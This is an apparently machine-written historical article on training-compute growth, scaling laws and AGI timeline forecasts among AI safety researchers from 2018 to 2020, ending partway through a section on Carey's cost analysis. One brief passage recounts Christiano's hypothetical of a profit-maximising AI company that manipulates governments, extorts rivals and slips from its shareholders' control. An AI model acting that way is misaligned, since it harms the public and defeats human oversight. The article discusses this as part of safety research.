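# Training-compute growth and the scaling hypothesis among AI safety researchers, 2018 to 2020

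## Training compute, timelines and AI safety research before 2018

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. In 2018 OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012. In 2020 its researchers published formulas relating a language model's errors to the resources used to train it. That same year, its language model GPT-3 drew attention to the scaling hypothesis, the claim that enlarging simple neural networks and training them with more data and compute is enough, or nearly enough, to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, were particularly interested in these results because they wanted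 to know when AGI might arrive and what sort of system it might be.

### Training, loss and counting operations

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters, and the number of parameters is the model's size. A network for labelling photographs takes in pixel values, combines them with its parameters through many layers of multiplication and addition, and outputs a probability for each label. Training usually starts from random parameters. The computer runs an example through the network (the forward pass), measures how wrong the output was, works out which change to each parameter would have reduced the error (the backward pass), and adjusts all the parameters slightly in that direction. It repeats this with further examples, millions or billions of times.

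A language model is trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The average error of its predictions is called the loss. The error of a single prediction is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the error is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives an error of 1 bit, 1/8 gives 3 bits and 1/256 gives 8 bits. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gives rough figures for a model that predicts text one character at a time. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Using only the frequencies of letters and spaces reduces the loss to around 5 bits, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4.

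Researchers count training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. For large totals, OpenAI used the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI compared this unit to the kilowatt-hour in *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), since both multiply a rate by a length of time.

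The appendix to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* includes a worked count for ResNet, an image-recognition network. One forward pass takes 11.4 billion paired multiplications and additions, so double that number in FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, which brings in a factor of 3. The training set held 1.2 million images and the network went through it 128 times. So:

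11.4 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 128 ≈ 10^19 FLOP

Dividing by 8.64 × 10^19 gives about 0.12 petaflop/s-days.

### Exponential growth and power laws on logarithmic axes

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Two kinds of straight line on such axes recur in the history of training compute, and they are easy to confuse because both look like steady progress.

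If compute grows exponentially from C₀, doubling every T months, then after t months it is C = C₀ × 2^(t/T). Taking logarithms gives log C = log C₀ + (t/T) × log 2, so plotting compute on a logarithmic axis against time on a linear axis produces a straight line whose slope gives the doubling time. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, made such a chart of the computing power that $1,000 had bought in each year since 1900. He noted that the points curved upwards, which means growth was faster than exponential.

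A power law relates two quantities without reference to time. Multiplying one by a fixed factor multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Gwern used the example loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048) from the GPT-3 results, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. Its graph is a straight line only when both axes are logarithmic, and the slope is the exponent, −0.048. At GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days the formula gives a loss of about 1.73, and at a thousand times as much compute about 1.24. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by roughly 10%, so halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute.

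The two trends can be combined. If compute doubles every 3.4 months, it grows about 11.5-fold in a year, and under this formula the loss then falls by about 11% a year, which is slow compared with the growth in compute. Neither trend shows how much an 11% lower loss changes what a model can do. A straight line through past points also gives no reason why the next point should fall on it.

### Who the safety researchers were

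AI safety was a tiny field in the mid-2010s. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a survey by a guest author for AI Impacts, counted organisations with explicit programmes to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. In 2014 nearly all of that work was done at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, which worked mostly on broad strategic questions, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Together they spent $1.75 million that year. Spending roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015 and again to about $6.6 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had such a programme.

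MIRI was still the largest research group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows. It worked on the mathematics of reasoning and decision-making and put little emphasis on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, probably came second with the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google research group, had perhaps 0.5 to 1.5. These numbers are rough, since the survey's industry figures came from conversations. The survey also assumed a cost of $300,000 per industry researcher, so someone who moved from a poorly funded charity post to a laboratory would count for about ten times as much spending as before, without necessarily doing more work. The count leaves out computer scientists who worked on verifying or controlling software for other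 reasons.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, supported both MIRI and OpenAI. Its head, Karnofsky (2016), announced in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that risks from advanced AI would be a major priority that year. Its programme officer for the subject, Dewey (2017), divided the risks in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* into misalignment, where AI systems do not reliably do what people want, and strategic risks, which come from how powerful actors respond to AI. AI Impacts, a small forecasting group, collected evidence on when advanced AI might come, including a survey of several hundred machine-learning researchers and data on the price of computing.

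Some of these people later measured training compute themselves. AI Impacts attributes the 2018 compute figures to Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, and Amodei had been first author of a widely used 2016 list of concrete safety problems. The circle was small. Amodei, Paul Christiano, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Tom Brown, later first author of the GPT-3 paper, were among the six people who wrote a 2017 paper on training AI from human preferences. The researchers understood the measurements unusually well, but many of those who drew conclusions from them were colleagues or took money from the same funder, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers would be.

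### Why timelines mattered

Timelines are a person's estimates of when AI of a stated level will arrive. They directly affected decisions about what to do next in a field with a few dozen staff. Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10% chance of it by 2036. Open Philanthropy's case for spending relied on that estimate. According to *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the cause would still have been important enough to be a focus area if the chance within 20 years had been negligible, but it would have had a lower priority.

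In November 2016, Christiano put a rough figure on this for individual researchers. Using a simple rule of thumb, he guessed that an hour of safety work is perhaps ten times as important if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later. He reasoned that each hour adds less as more work is done on a problem, and a late arrival leaves time for much more work. If the factor of ten is even roughly right, a researcher should plan mainly for the early scenarios, even when they are not the most likely ones, and evidence that makes them slightly more likely can change what is worth doing.

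### Forecasts from the growth of hardware

Moravec had been making such estimates since the 1970s. He worked out how much computing the brain does, then extended the price curve of computers to find when a machine of that power would become affordable.

For the first step, Moravec used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. He estimated that a retina performs about a million detections of edges and movement, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second, which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations a second. Moravec checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997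 with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because there is no independent measure of that fraction.

By his own later account, in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), the estimate went through several versions:

| When | Operations per second to match a brain | Machine that would supply them | Expected date |
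|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, built for a few billion dollars | In about ten years |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

His estimate of the required computing power rose a hundredfold, but from the mid-1980s his forecast date hardly moved, because computing got cheaper faster than he had first assumed. When computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimate of the brain's computing power changes the date only slightly. If the price of computing halves every year, an error of a factor of ten shifts the date by little more than three years.

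The forecasts could not establish that intelligence would follow once the hardware existed. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI research, thought existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec replied that although computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, the machines available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. When that limit lifted after 1990, programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive vehicles over long distances. He still allowed for a gap between hardware and ability, predicting that home computers would have the necessary power before 2030 and that machines would match the hardest human skills, such as movement and social interaction, within half a century.

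His estimate is also a rate, the speed at which a brain-like program would have to run, and does not give the total compute needed to train one. Converting it to a total requires a further assumption. If training means running at 10^14 operations a second for 30 years, as a person does while growing up, the total is about 1,100 petaflop/s-days, less than a third of what OpenAI used for GPT-3. GPT-3 was not the equal of an educated adult, so reaching that total cannot have been sufficient by itself.

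Moravec underestimated how much people would spend on computing for AI. He noted in 1998 that the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's computing power, but he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human being when humans were so plentiful. He therefore expected that AI would not arrive until computers were cheap. OpenAI later attributed the growth in training compute primarily to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

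In his yearly review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) charted a similar curve, the speed of the world's fastest computers over 50 years, and expected 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020. He concluded instead that computing power was unlikely to be the obstacle any longer and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. More compute still helped, because it gave researchers a better tool for the search and let them get by with less efficient algorithms. He thought neuroscience had largely worked out how the brain learns from reward. He considered the cortex harder, and guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for it within ten years. He therefore gave 2025 as the most likely date for roughly human-level AGI, with a mean of 2028 and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036.

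Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI, objected in the comments to how narrow that range was. He wrote that people with comparable knowledge did not give similarly clustered dates, so Legg needed to explain why the others were wrong to justify 90% confidence in an 18-year window. He named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as an expert who disagreed strongly. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends roughly agreed with him, but admitted that this was probably a biased sample. Shulman's objection is a good one, and Legg's reply does not really answer it. Still, Legg's forecast has barely changed since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he gives even odds of an agent by that year that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and expects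 AI that covers the whole human range three to six years later.

Many people who knew these forecasts did not trust them. By 2020 Gwern thought Moravec's dates were holding up, but recalled that in 2004 the approach had "smacked of numerology", because no general algorithm existed that improved simply with more compute.

### Christiano's argument for preparing for "prosaic" AI

By 2016 deep learning looked as if it might be such an algorithm, and Christiano asked what that would mean for safety research. He completed a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, then worked at OpenAI on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want), where he eventually ran the language-model alignment team (Filan 2021). He was concerned with what he called "prosaic" AGI, a system that can replicate human behaviour although its makers have found no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. They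 would have built it by applying known methods, above all neural networks and reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), with far more computing power.

He gave this a chance of more than 10%. As evidence, he cited the previous 30 years, in which learning algorithms with plenty of data and computation had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require an understanding of how to think. He also argued that if AGI came soon, it was much more likely to be prosaic, because there would have been little time to develop anything else.

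He argued that such a system would be dangerous because reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can calculate, and nobody knew how to express human wishes in that form. He imagined an automated company trained to maximise profit. It might make better and cheaper goods than its human competitors, but it might also manipulate governments or extort its rivals. Its shareholders would benefit only while they kept effective control of its hardware and reward. People could agree to use only weakened systems, but anyone who broke the agreement would gain an advantage, and even a few defectors might overtake everyone else.

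Christiano thought that safety researchers would gain little by waiting until prosaic AGI existed. By definition, building it would reveal no deep new principle, and the safety proposals of 2016 could not yet be implemented because nobody knew what code to write, not because they lacked details about network designs or training settings. He also argued that knowing the missing details in advance would speed up the work by at most a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely possibility. If the most likely design has a probability of one in four, a researcher who bets on it loses at most a factor of four. Even if AGI did need some new idea, it would probably reuse many of the same techniques, and work on them would carry over.

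The main disagreement came from MIRI, where several researchers believed that aligning a prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They thought safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence, and that humanity would be in serious trouble if AGI came first. Christiano replied that proving alignment impossible would require ruling out every possible solution, and that no existing argument came close. If the problem was insoluble, it was important to establish that early, because the world would then have to rely on coordination between developers. This reply challenges MIRI's confidence more than its choice of work, because a researcher who gives prosaic alignment a small chance of success and expects AGI to be decades away can still reasonably prefer foundational research.

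Much therefore depended on how likely it was that known methods would reach AGI with more compute, and how soon. Christiano could draw on the general record of machine learning and his own judgement, but he had no figures for how fast the compute used in large training runs was growing or how much additional compute improved a model.

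## The 2018 measurement of training compute and its extensions

Amodei and his OpenAI colleague Danny Hernandez published the first of these figures on 16 May 2018, in OpenAI's post *AI and compute*. Its chart, titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, plots the training compute of 15 AI systems against time. AlexNet is the image-recognition network that started the wave of interest in deep learning in 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

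### Choosing the systems and counting their operations

Amodei and Hernandez picked results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and were published with enough detail to estimate that compute. They measured compute per model because they thought it was more likely than chip speed or data centre size to track how powerful the best models are.

This selection method favours experiments that used a lot of compute. OpenAI listed some important results that had needed little compute and left them out of the trend. One was the Transformer, the network design that GPT-3 later used. Training for its 2017 paper took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, roughly 20,000 times less than AlphaGo Zero took that year. The trend therefore describes how much compute the largest runs used, and it can't be used to infer how much a new idea needs.

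Amodei and Hernandez estimated the number of operations each training run actually performed, which was well below what the chips could have performed at peak speed. They counted low-precision and high-precision operations the same. They ignored ensembles, in which a team trains several models and combines their answers.

For most systems they could count operations directly, as in the ResNet example above. One forward pass of AlexNet takes about 0.75 billion paired multiplications and additions, and training went through 1.2 million images 90 times. With the same factors of 2 and 3 as before:

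0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP ≈ 0.0056 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI printed 0.0054, so it probably multiplied less rounded inputs.

When a paper gave too little detail for this, they estimated compute from chip time. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.00158 petaflop/s. Chips rarely run at their peak, so Amodei and Hernandez assumed, from their own experience, that a GPU runs at about 33% of its theoretical maximum and an ordinary processor at 17%.

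2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

Using exactly a third gives the 0.0058 that they published. They computed several other systems both ways as a check:

| System | Task | By counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | By chip time (petaflop/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
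| DeepSpeech2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Designing image-recognition networks | 22 | 31 |

The pairs agree within a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's arithmetic is a little careless in places. For example, the inputs it printed for Seq2Seq multiply out to 0.13, not 0.085. But OpenAI said it aimed only to be right within a factor of 2 or 3, and in most cases the researchers who had built the systems confirmed the estimate.

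The training compute for Google's translation system was harder to estimate. The published experiment took about 2.5 petaflop/s-days, but the production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data and went through it once instead of ten times, which implies 10 to 100 times as much compute. Amodei and Hernandez multiplied by 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, and plotted 79 petaflop/s-days. That multiplier alone could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

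### From a 300,000-fold increase to a 3.4-month doubling time

A 300,000-fold increase is about 18.2 doublings. AlexNet dates from the autumn of 2012 and AlphaGo Zero from October 2017, about 61 months later, which works out to 3.35 months per doubling. Amodei and Hernandez fitted a line through all the points instead of using only the first and last. Their result was nearly the same, at 3.43 months in the original caption, which AI Impacts reproduced.

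Errors in the individual counts have little effect on the doubling time. If the AlexNet estimate were three times too low and the AlphaGo Zero estimate three times too high, the true increase would be about 33,000-fold, or 15 doublings, and the doubling time would be 4.1 months. With both errors reversed, it would be 2.9 months. The choice of systems matters more. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, used a much larger sample and found a doubling time of about six months for 2010 to 2022.

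OpenAI later changed the doubling times its post gave for training compute and for Moore's law. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, and people often apply it loosely to computing power.) AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published a day after the post, preserves the original wording, which said that compute had doubled every 3.5 months, whereas Moore's law had an 18-month doubling period and would have produced only a 12-fold increase. The current version gives 3.4 months for compute, and two years and a 7-fold increase for Moore's law. The change from 3.5 to 3.4 comes from rounding 3.43. The change to Moore's law makes the contrast with ordinary hardware progress look stronger, although nothing about the 15 systems had changed. OpenAI was still using 3.5 months in December 2018,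 so quotations of 3.4 or 3.5 months refer to the same measurement.

### More chips, better chips and more money

OpenAI divided the history into four periods. Before 2012, few researchers used GPUs for machine learning, and training runs as large as those in its chart were difficult. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, for a total of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs, which were also faster, and reached 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days, but adding more chips brought diminishing returns. In 2016 and 2017, researchers found ways to overcome those diminishing returns, at least for some applications.

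One way was to process far more examples at once. Another was architecture search, in which a program trains many candidate networks side by side to find the best design. A third was expert iteration, which AlphaGo Zero used. The program plays many games in parallel, choosing its moves by searching ahead, and the network learns to imitate those moves. Specialised processors, such as Google's TPUs, and faster connections between chips also helped.

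By OpenAI's own figures, training compute grew about 5,400-fold from AlexNet to Neural Architecture Search, mostly because the later system used more chips. AlexNet ran on two chips for 5.5 days, while Neural Architecture Search ran on 800 chips, each about 2.7 times as fast, for 28 days. The number of chips therefore accounts for a factor of 400, the longer run for about 5 and the faster chips for 2.7. This is only one pair of systems, and the comparison is awkward because the total for Neural Architecture Search covers the training of 12,800 separate networks. But it fits OpenAI's view that parallel chips and spending mattered most.

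Money and technique are hard to separate. A laboratory that wants a result within a month needs enough money to buy the chips and a training method that can use them all at once, and either can be the obstacle. In May 2018 nobody had a good way to predict when the training method would be the obstacle.

### How many chips can work on one model at once

A network in training processes a batch of examples, adjusts its parameters, and then uses the adjusted parameters to process the next batch. Many chips can share the examples within a batch, but the batches must be processed in order. Adding chips can therefore shorten a run only if a bigger batch produces a better adjustment.

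McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a way to predict how large a useful batch is. They thanked Christiano for the project's initial ideas. Their measure concerns the gradient, the list of numbers that shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. A batch gives only an estimate of the gradient over all the data, because each example pulls the parameters in a somewhat different direction. The simple form of the gradient noise scale is:

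B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the true gradient, |G|² is its squared length, and tr(Σ) is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all parameters. Averaging over a batch of B examples divides that variance by B, so the noise scale is the batch size at which the random error in the estimated gradient is about as large as the gradient itself.

McCandlish and colleagues then worked out how much one well-chosen adjustment can reduce the loss, as a share of what the true gradient would allow:

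share of the maximum improvement = 1 / (1 + B_noise / B)

If the noise scale is 1,000, a batch of 10 achieves about 1% of the maximum progress per training step and a batch of 20 about 2%, so doubling the chips nearly halves the training time. A batch of 1,000 achieves 50%. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 raises the share only from 91% to 95%, so most of the extra compute is wasted.

The same reasoning gives a trade-off between time and compute for a whole training run. If S is the number of adjustments and E the number of examples processed, then:

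(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the fewest parameter updates that could reach a given level of performance, and E_min is the fewest training examples. A run that uses twice S_min updates also uses twice E_min examples, and McCandlish and colleagues called its batch size the critical batch size. Training faster requires more examples, and getting within 10% of S_min takes 11 times E_min.

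To test this they trained networks at many batch sizes, tuned the size of the adjustments separately for each, and compared the critical batch size with the noise scale. These are some of their averages over training:

| Task | Critical batch size | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing and reconstructing pictures of house numbers | 40 | 2 |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 200 | 900 |
| Recognising photographs (ImageNet) | 15,000 | 30,000 |
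| Predicting text, in tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota 2, a battle video game, one player a side | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Dota 2, five players a side | More than 8,000,000 (estimate) | 24,000,000 |

The noise scale usually predicts the largest useful batch size to within a factor of about ten, which is helpful when that size might be anywhere between 40 and several million. It was off by a factor of 20 on the house numbers, and the researchers could not explain why. The full experiment for five-player Dota would have taken too much compute, so they used the batch size that OpenAI's Dota team was already using as a lower bound. This made the test of the theory weakest on the task that needed the most compute. The theory also covers only the best next adjustment, which may not be the best route over a whole run, and it applies to performance on the training data, not on new examples.

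The noise scale typically rose at least tenfold during training. A network first learns features that appear almost everywhere, such as edges in photographs, from a few examples. Later it learns rarer and more complicated features, which take more examples. Harder tasks also had larger noise scales. Larger language models had about the same noise scale as smaller ones at equal loss, but they eventually reached a lower loss, where the noise scale was higher.

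OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) argued that if harder tasks and better models tolerate larger batches, future training runs can use more chips than past ones could, easing one technical limit on the growth of compute. The experiments are good evidence about that limit, but they did not address whether anyone would buy the chips.

### The trend before 2012

In 2019 four other OpenAI researchers, Girish Sastry, Jack Clark, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, extended the chart back to 1959. They added ten older papers, according to Sevilla and colleagues. The earliest system was the perceptron, a simple learning machine, and the others included programs that read text aloud, steered a vehicle and played backgammon.

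From 1959 to 2012, training compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. At that pace, the 18 doublings between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero would have taken 36 years. The older estimates are rougher than the later ones. Many papers left out details of their computers, so OpenAI aimed only to get the order of magnitude right. Errors of that size have little effect on the trend over half a century, but ten papers spread over 53 years are too few to show much about changes over shorter periods.

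That weakens OpenAI's observation in the addendum that the compute figures show little trace of the booms and "winters" (periods when funding dried up) that historians usually describe in AI research. A gap of several years between systems could easily hide a boom or a winter. The addendum also covers only systems that learn from data, so it excludes expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules), which had attracted much of the investment.

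The 2019 addendum to "AI and Compute" suggested that technical limits and a reluctance to pay for large experiments had kept the growth of training compute close to Moore's law before 2012, but it said the data were too thin for a strong conclusion. It also recommended more public funding for academic AI research, since some of that research was becoming too expensive for universities.

### Falling compute for the same result

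A count of operations does not reflect improvements in how efficiently researchers use them. In May 2020, Hernandez and Tom Brown measured one such improvement in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They compared how much compute it took in different years to match AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the test images.

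They took public code for AlexNet and later networks, trained most of them with standard settings, and noted when each one matched AlexNet. As in the earlier counts, they multiplied the operations per image by the numbers of images and passes. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image (again counting a multiplication and an addition as one). EfficientNet-b0, a Google network from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. The number of images is the same for both and cancels out:

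(90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44

So the 44-fold reduction follows from the published inputs. About a factor of 22 came from needing fewer passes and a factor of 2 from using less compute per pass. The appendix's absolute totals are roughly 256 times what the paper's formula gives, but the error affects every network equally and leaves the ratio unchanged.

The 16-month doubling time is less exact. A 44-fold reduction is 5.5 doublings, or one every 15.4 months over the seven years given in the abstract. The paper's results table gives the period as six years, which would make it one every 13.2 months. On either figure, efficiency improved faster than Moore's law, which would have cut the cost 11-fold in seven years.

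The starting point is a bigger source of doubt. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Hernandez and Brown calculated that the reduction would have been 30-fold if training had stopped there. They also smoothed the later networks' learning-rate schedules, which often improved the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. But they did little to tune those networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly, and further tuning could only have increased the gain.

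Newer networks did not always need less compute to match AlexNet's accuracy. VGG, which eventually surpassed that accuracy, needed more compute than AlexNet to reach it. Hernandez and Brown attributed most of the progress to five changes, including adding connections that let information skip layers, omitting many of the possible links between a network's parts, and searching automatically for better designs. They had not tested how much each change contributed.

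Efficiency improved faster on other tasks, but the evidence is weaker. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, matched it a year later with an eighth of the compute, but that was the work of one research group. For translation, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports a 61-fold reduction in three years. It puts the training compute of the older system, Seq2Seq, at 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP and attributes that figure to the 2018 post. But the post gives 0.085 petaflop/s-days, or 7.3 × 10^18 FLOP, which would make the reduction about 11-fold. The larger FLOP figure may cover the full ensemble of five Seq2Seq networks, which OpenAI deliberately left out of its 2018 count.

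Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two trends to estimate "effective compute", the compute that researchers using 2012 methods would have needed to match the systems of 2018. By 2018, compute had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency 25-fold, for a combined factor of 7.5 million. That is 18 doublings from more compute and almost 5 from better methods.

The paper describes this estimate as speculative and 25 as probably too low. Its method measures progress only after a system first achieves a result, so it leaves out the progress that made the result possible. The paper's guess is that enlarging DQN, an early program for playing Atari games, until it could play Go as well as DeepMind's first AlphaGo might have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. For this reason, the paper draws no conclusion about whether hardware or algorithms contributed more.

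### What the authors predicted

Amodei and Hernandez gave several reasons why the 2018 trend might continue. Start-ups were designing chips for AI, and researchers could combine the new methods of using many chips at once. OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also used most of their neural-network computing to run finished models, and they could switch some of those chips to training. But cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and physics would limit their efficiency.

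OpenAI concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". This cautious claim allows for the trend to stop, and it gives no probability and no date for any particular ability. OpenAI said that past trends could not show how long the growth would last or what would happen during it, but that a reasonable chance of rapid progress was enough to make it urgent to address safety and malicious use. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, soon objected that growth at this rate would quickly become unaffordable.

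OpenAI was more reserved in 2020. It declined to speculate about whether the efficiency trend would continue, saying that a credible forecast would be a substantial project of its own. Hernandez and Brown did say that their measurements should raise readers' expectations modestly for the near future, and perhaps a great deal for the long term if efficiency kept improving at the same rate. They added that if efficiency doubled only every five years, this would count against those expectations, as a sign that progress in algorithms had slowed.

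Hernandez was more willing to talk about forecasting in person. He had worked on prediction at the video-streaming company Twitch and advised Open Philanthropy on forecasting before he joined OpenAI's Foresight team, one of its safety teams. In an interview with Arden Koehler, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he called extending a line one of the most reliable ways to predict the future, provided one has some idea of what would stop it. But he considered Moore's law the most important line over 20 or 30 years, and said the recent surge in training compute might look like an aberration a century later.

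He also called AI progress one of the "fuzzier" things he had ever tried to measure. The 2018 chart shows only the compute used in training, so it didn't require a measure of progress. OpenAI wrote that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably in many existing areas, but it published no performance measurements alongside the compute data.

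## What the compute trend was taken to imply, 2018 to 2020

OpenAI's chart showed a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used by the largest training runs, but not how much progress that compute had produced. Some readers concluded that AGI might be close. Others concluded that progress required far more compute than people had realised and would soon slow down.

### Brockman's case for taking near-term AGI seriously

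Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, told two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives on 26 June 2018 that AGI might arrive sooner than people commonly expected. He defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* considered data, compute and algorithms separately. Brockman argued that data was becoming less of an obstacle because new systems could learn from unlabelled text or generate their own examples. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, for example, played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. Compute was growing quickly, and OpenAI knew of more than 45 start-ups building computers for AI, most of them with proven technology. He left open whether existing algorithms were good enough. The networks of 2018 used a design from the 1980s and had plenty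 of room to grow, since they had about as many artificial neurons as an insect has real ones, though he warned that the two numbers are not directly comparable.

At the hearing, Brockman said that OpenAI expected the growth in compute to continue for another five years with existing hardware technology. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the record of the hearing, records him comparing the increase so far to a phone battery that used to last a day and now lasted 800 years. After five more years of growth, it would last 100 million years. His arithmetic is right, since doubling every 3.5 months for five years gives a factor of about 145,000. He was more cautious in the written version, where he expected the trend to continue but gave no end date, and predicted only "substantial increases in compute each year" for at least five years. Compute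 that tripled every year would fit that wording but grow far more slowly than he told the committee.

Representative Daniel Lipinski asked why Brockman's view differed from that of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Its chief scientist, Tim Persons, had just testified that general AI was unlikely to be fully achieved for decades, if at all. Brockman cited the growth figures, but said they meant only that nobody could rule out AGI coming soon, not that it would. Persons replied that it is hard to imitate human intelligence when nobody has properly defined it. Brockman had made a similar point to his own answer in an interview the day before, VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018). He said nobody knew whether the simple ideas behind recent systems would go further,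 because researchers had not yet reached the limits of those ideas.

Neither witness had evidence about how much a given increase in compute improves general ability. Brockman's argument works well against someone who is sure that AGI is decades away. But "we can't rule it out" is as consistent with a probability of 1% as with 40%, and a safety researcher choosing what to work on would want to know which.

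Still, Brockman's position had moved since 2016. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, later testified to the Senate that Brockman had told senators that year that AGI was probably between 10 and 100 years away. After the hearing, OpenAI's leaders kept presenting the trend in this way. In September 2018, *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI* (Brockman, 2018) linked it to the laboratory's recent results in robotics, Dota and language. In November, Brockman's co-founder Ilya Sutskever told a conference that people should take near-term AGI seriously. Synced (2018) wrote in its report on the conference that the power of the processors used for training had risen more than 300,000 times. Most of that increase came from laboratories using and paying for more chips, though a reader could easily take the report to mean that the chips themselves had improved that much.

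### Carey's estimate of when the money would run out

In July 2018, Ryan Carey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, analysed how long anyone could afford to sustain the growth in training compute. He used only the growth rate of compute, the rate at which its price was falling, the cost of the largest training run so far, and the most that anyone might spend on one.

At a doubling time of 3.5 months, compute rises tenfold in 0.97 years. Carey used two estimates from AI Impacts for how fast the price of computing falls: tenfold about every 4 years, the rate over the previous quarter-century, and tenfold about every 12 years, the more recent rate. Compute was growing much faster than its price was falling, so the cost of the largest training run had to rise almost as fast as compute.

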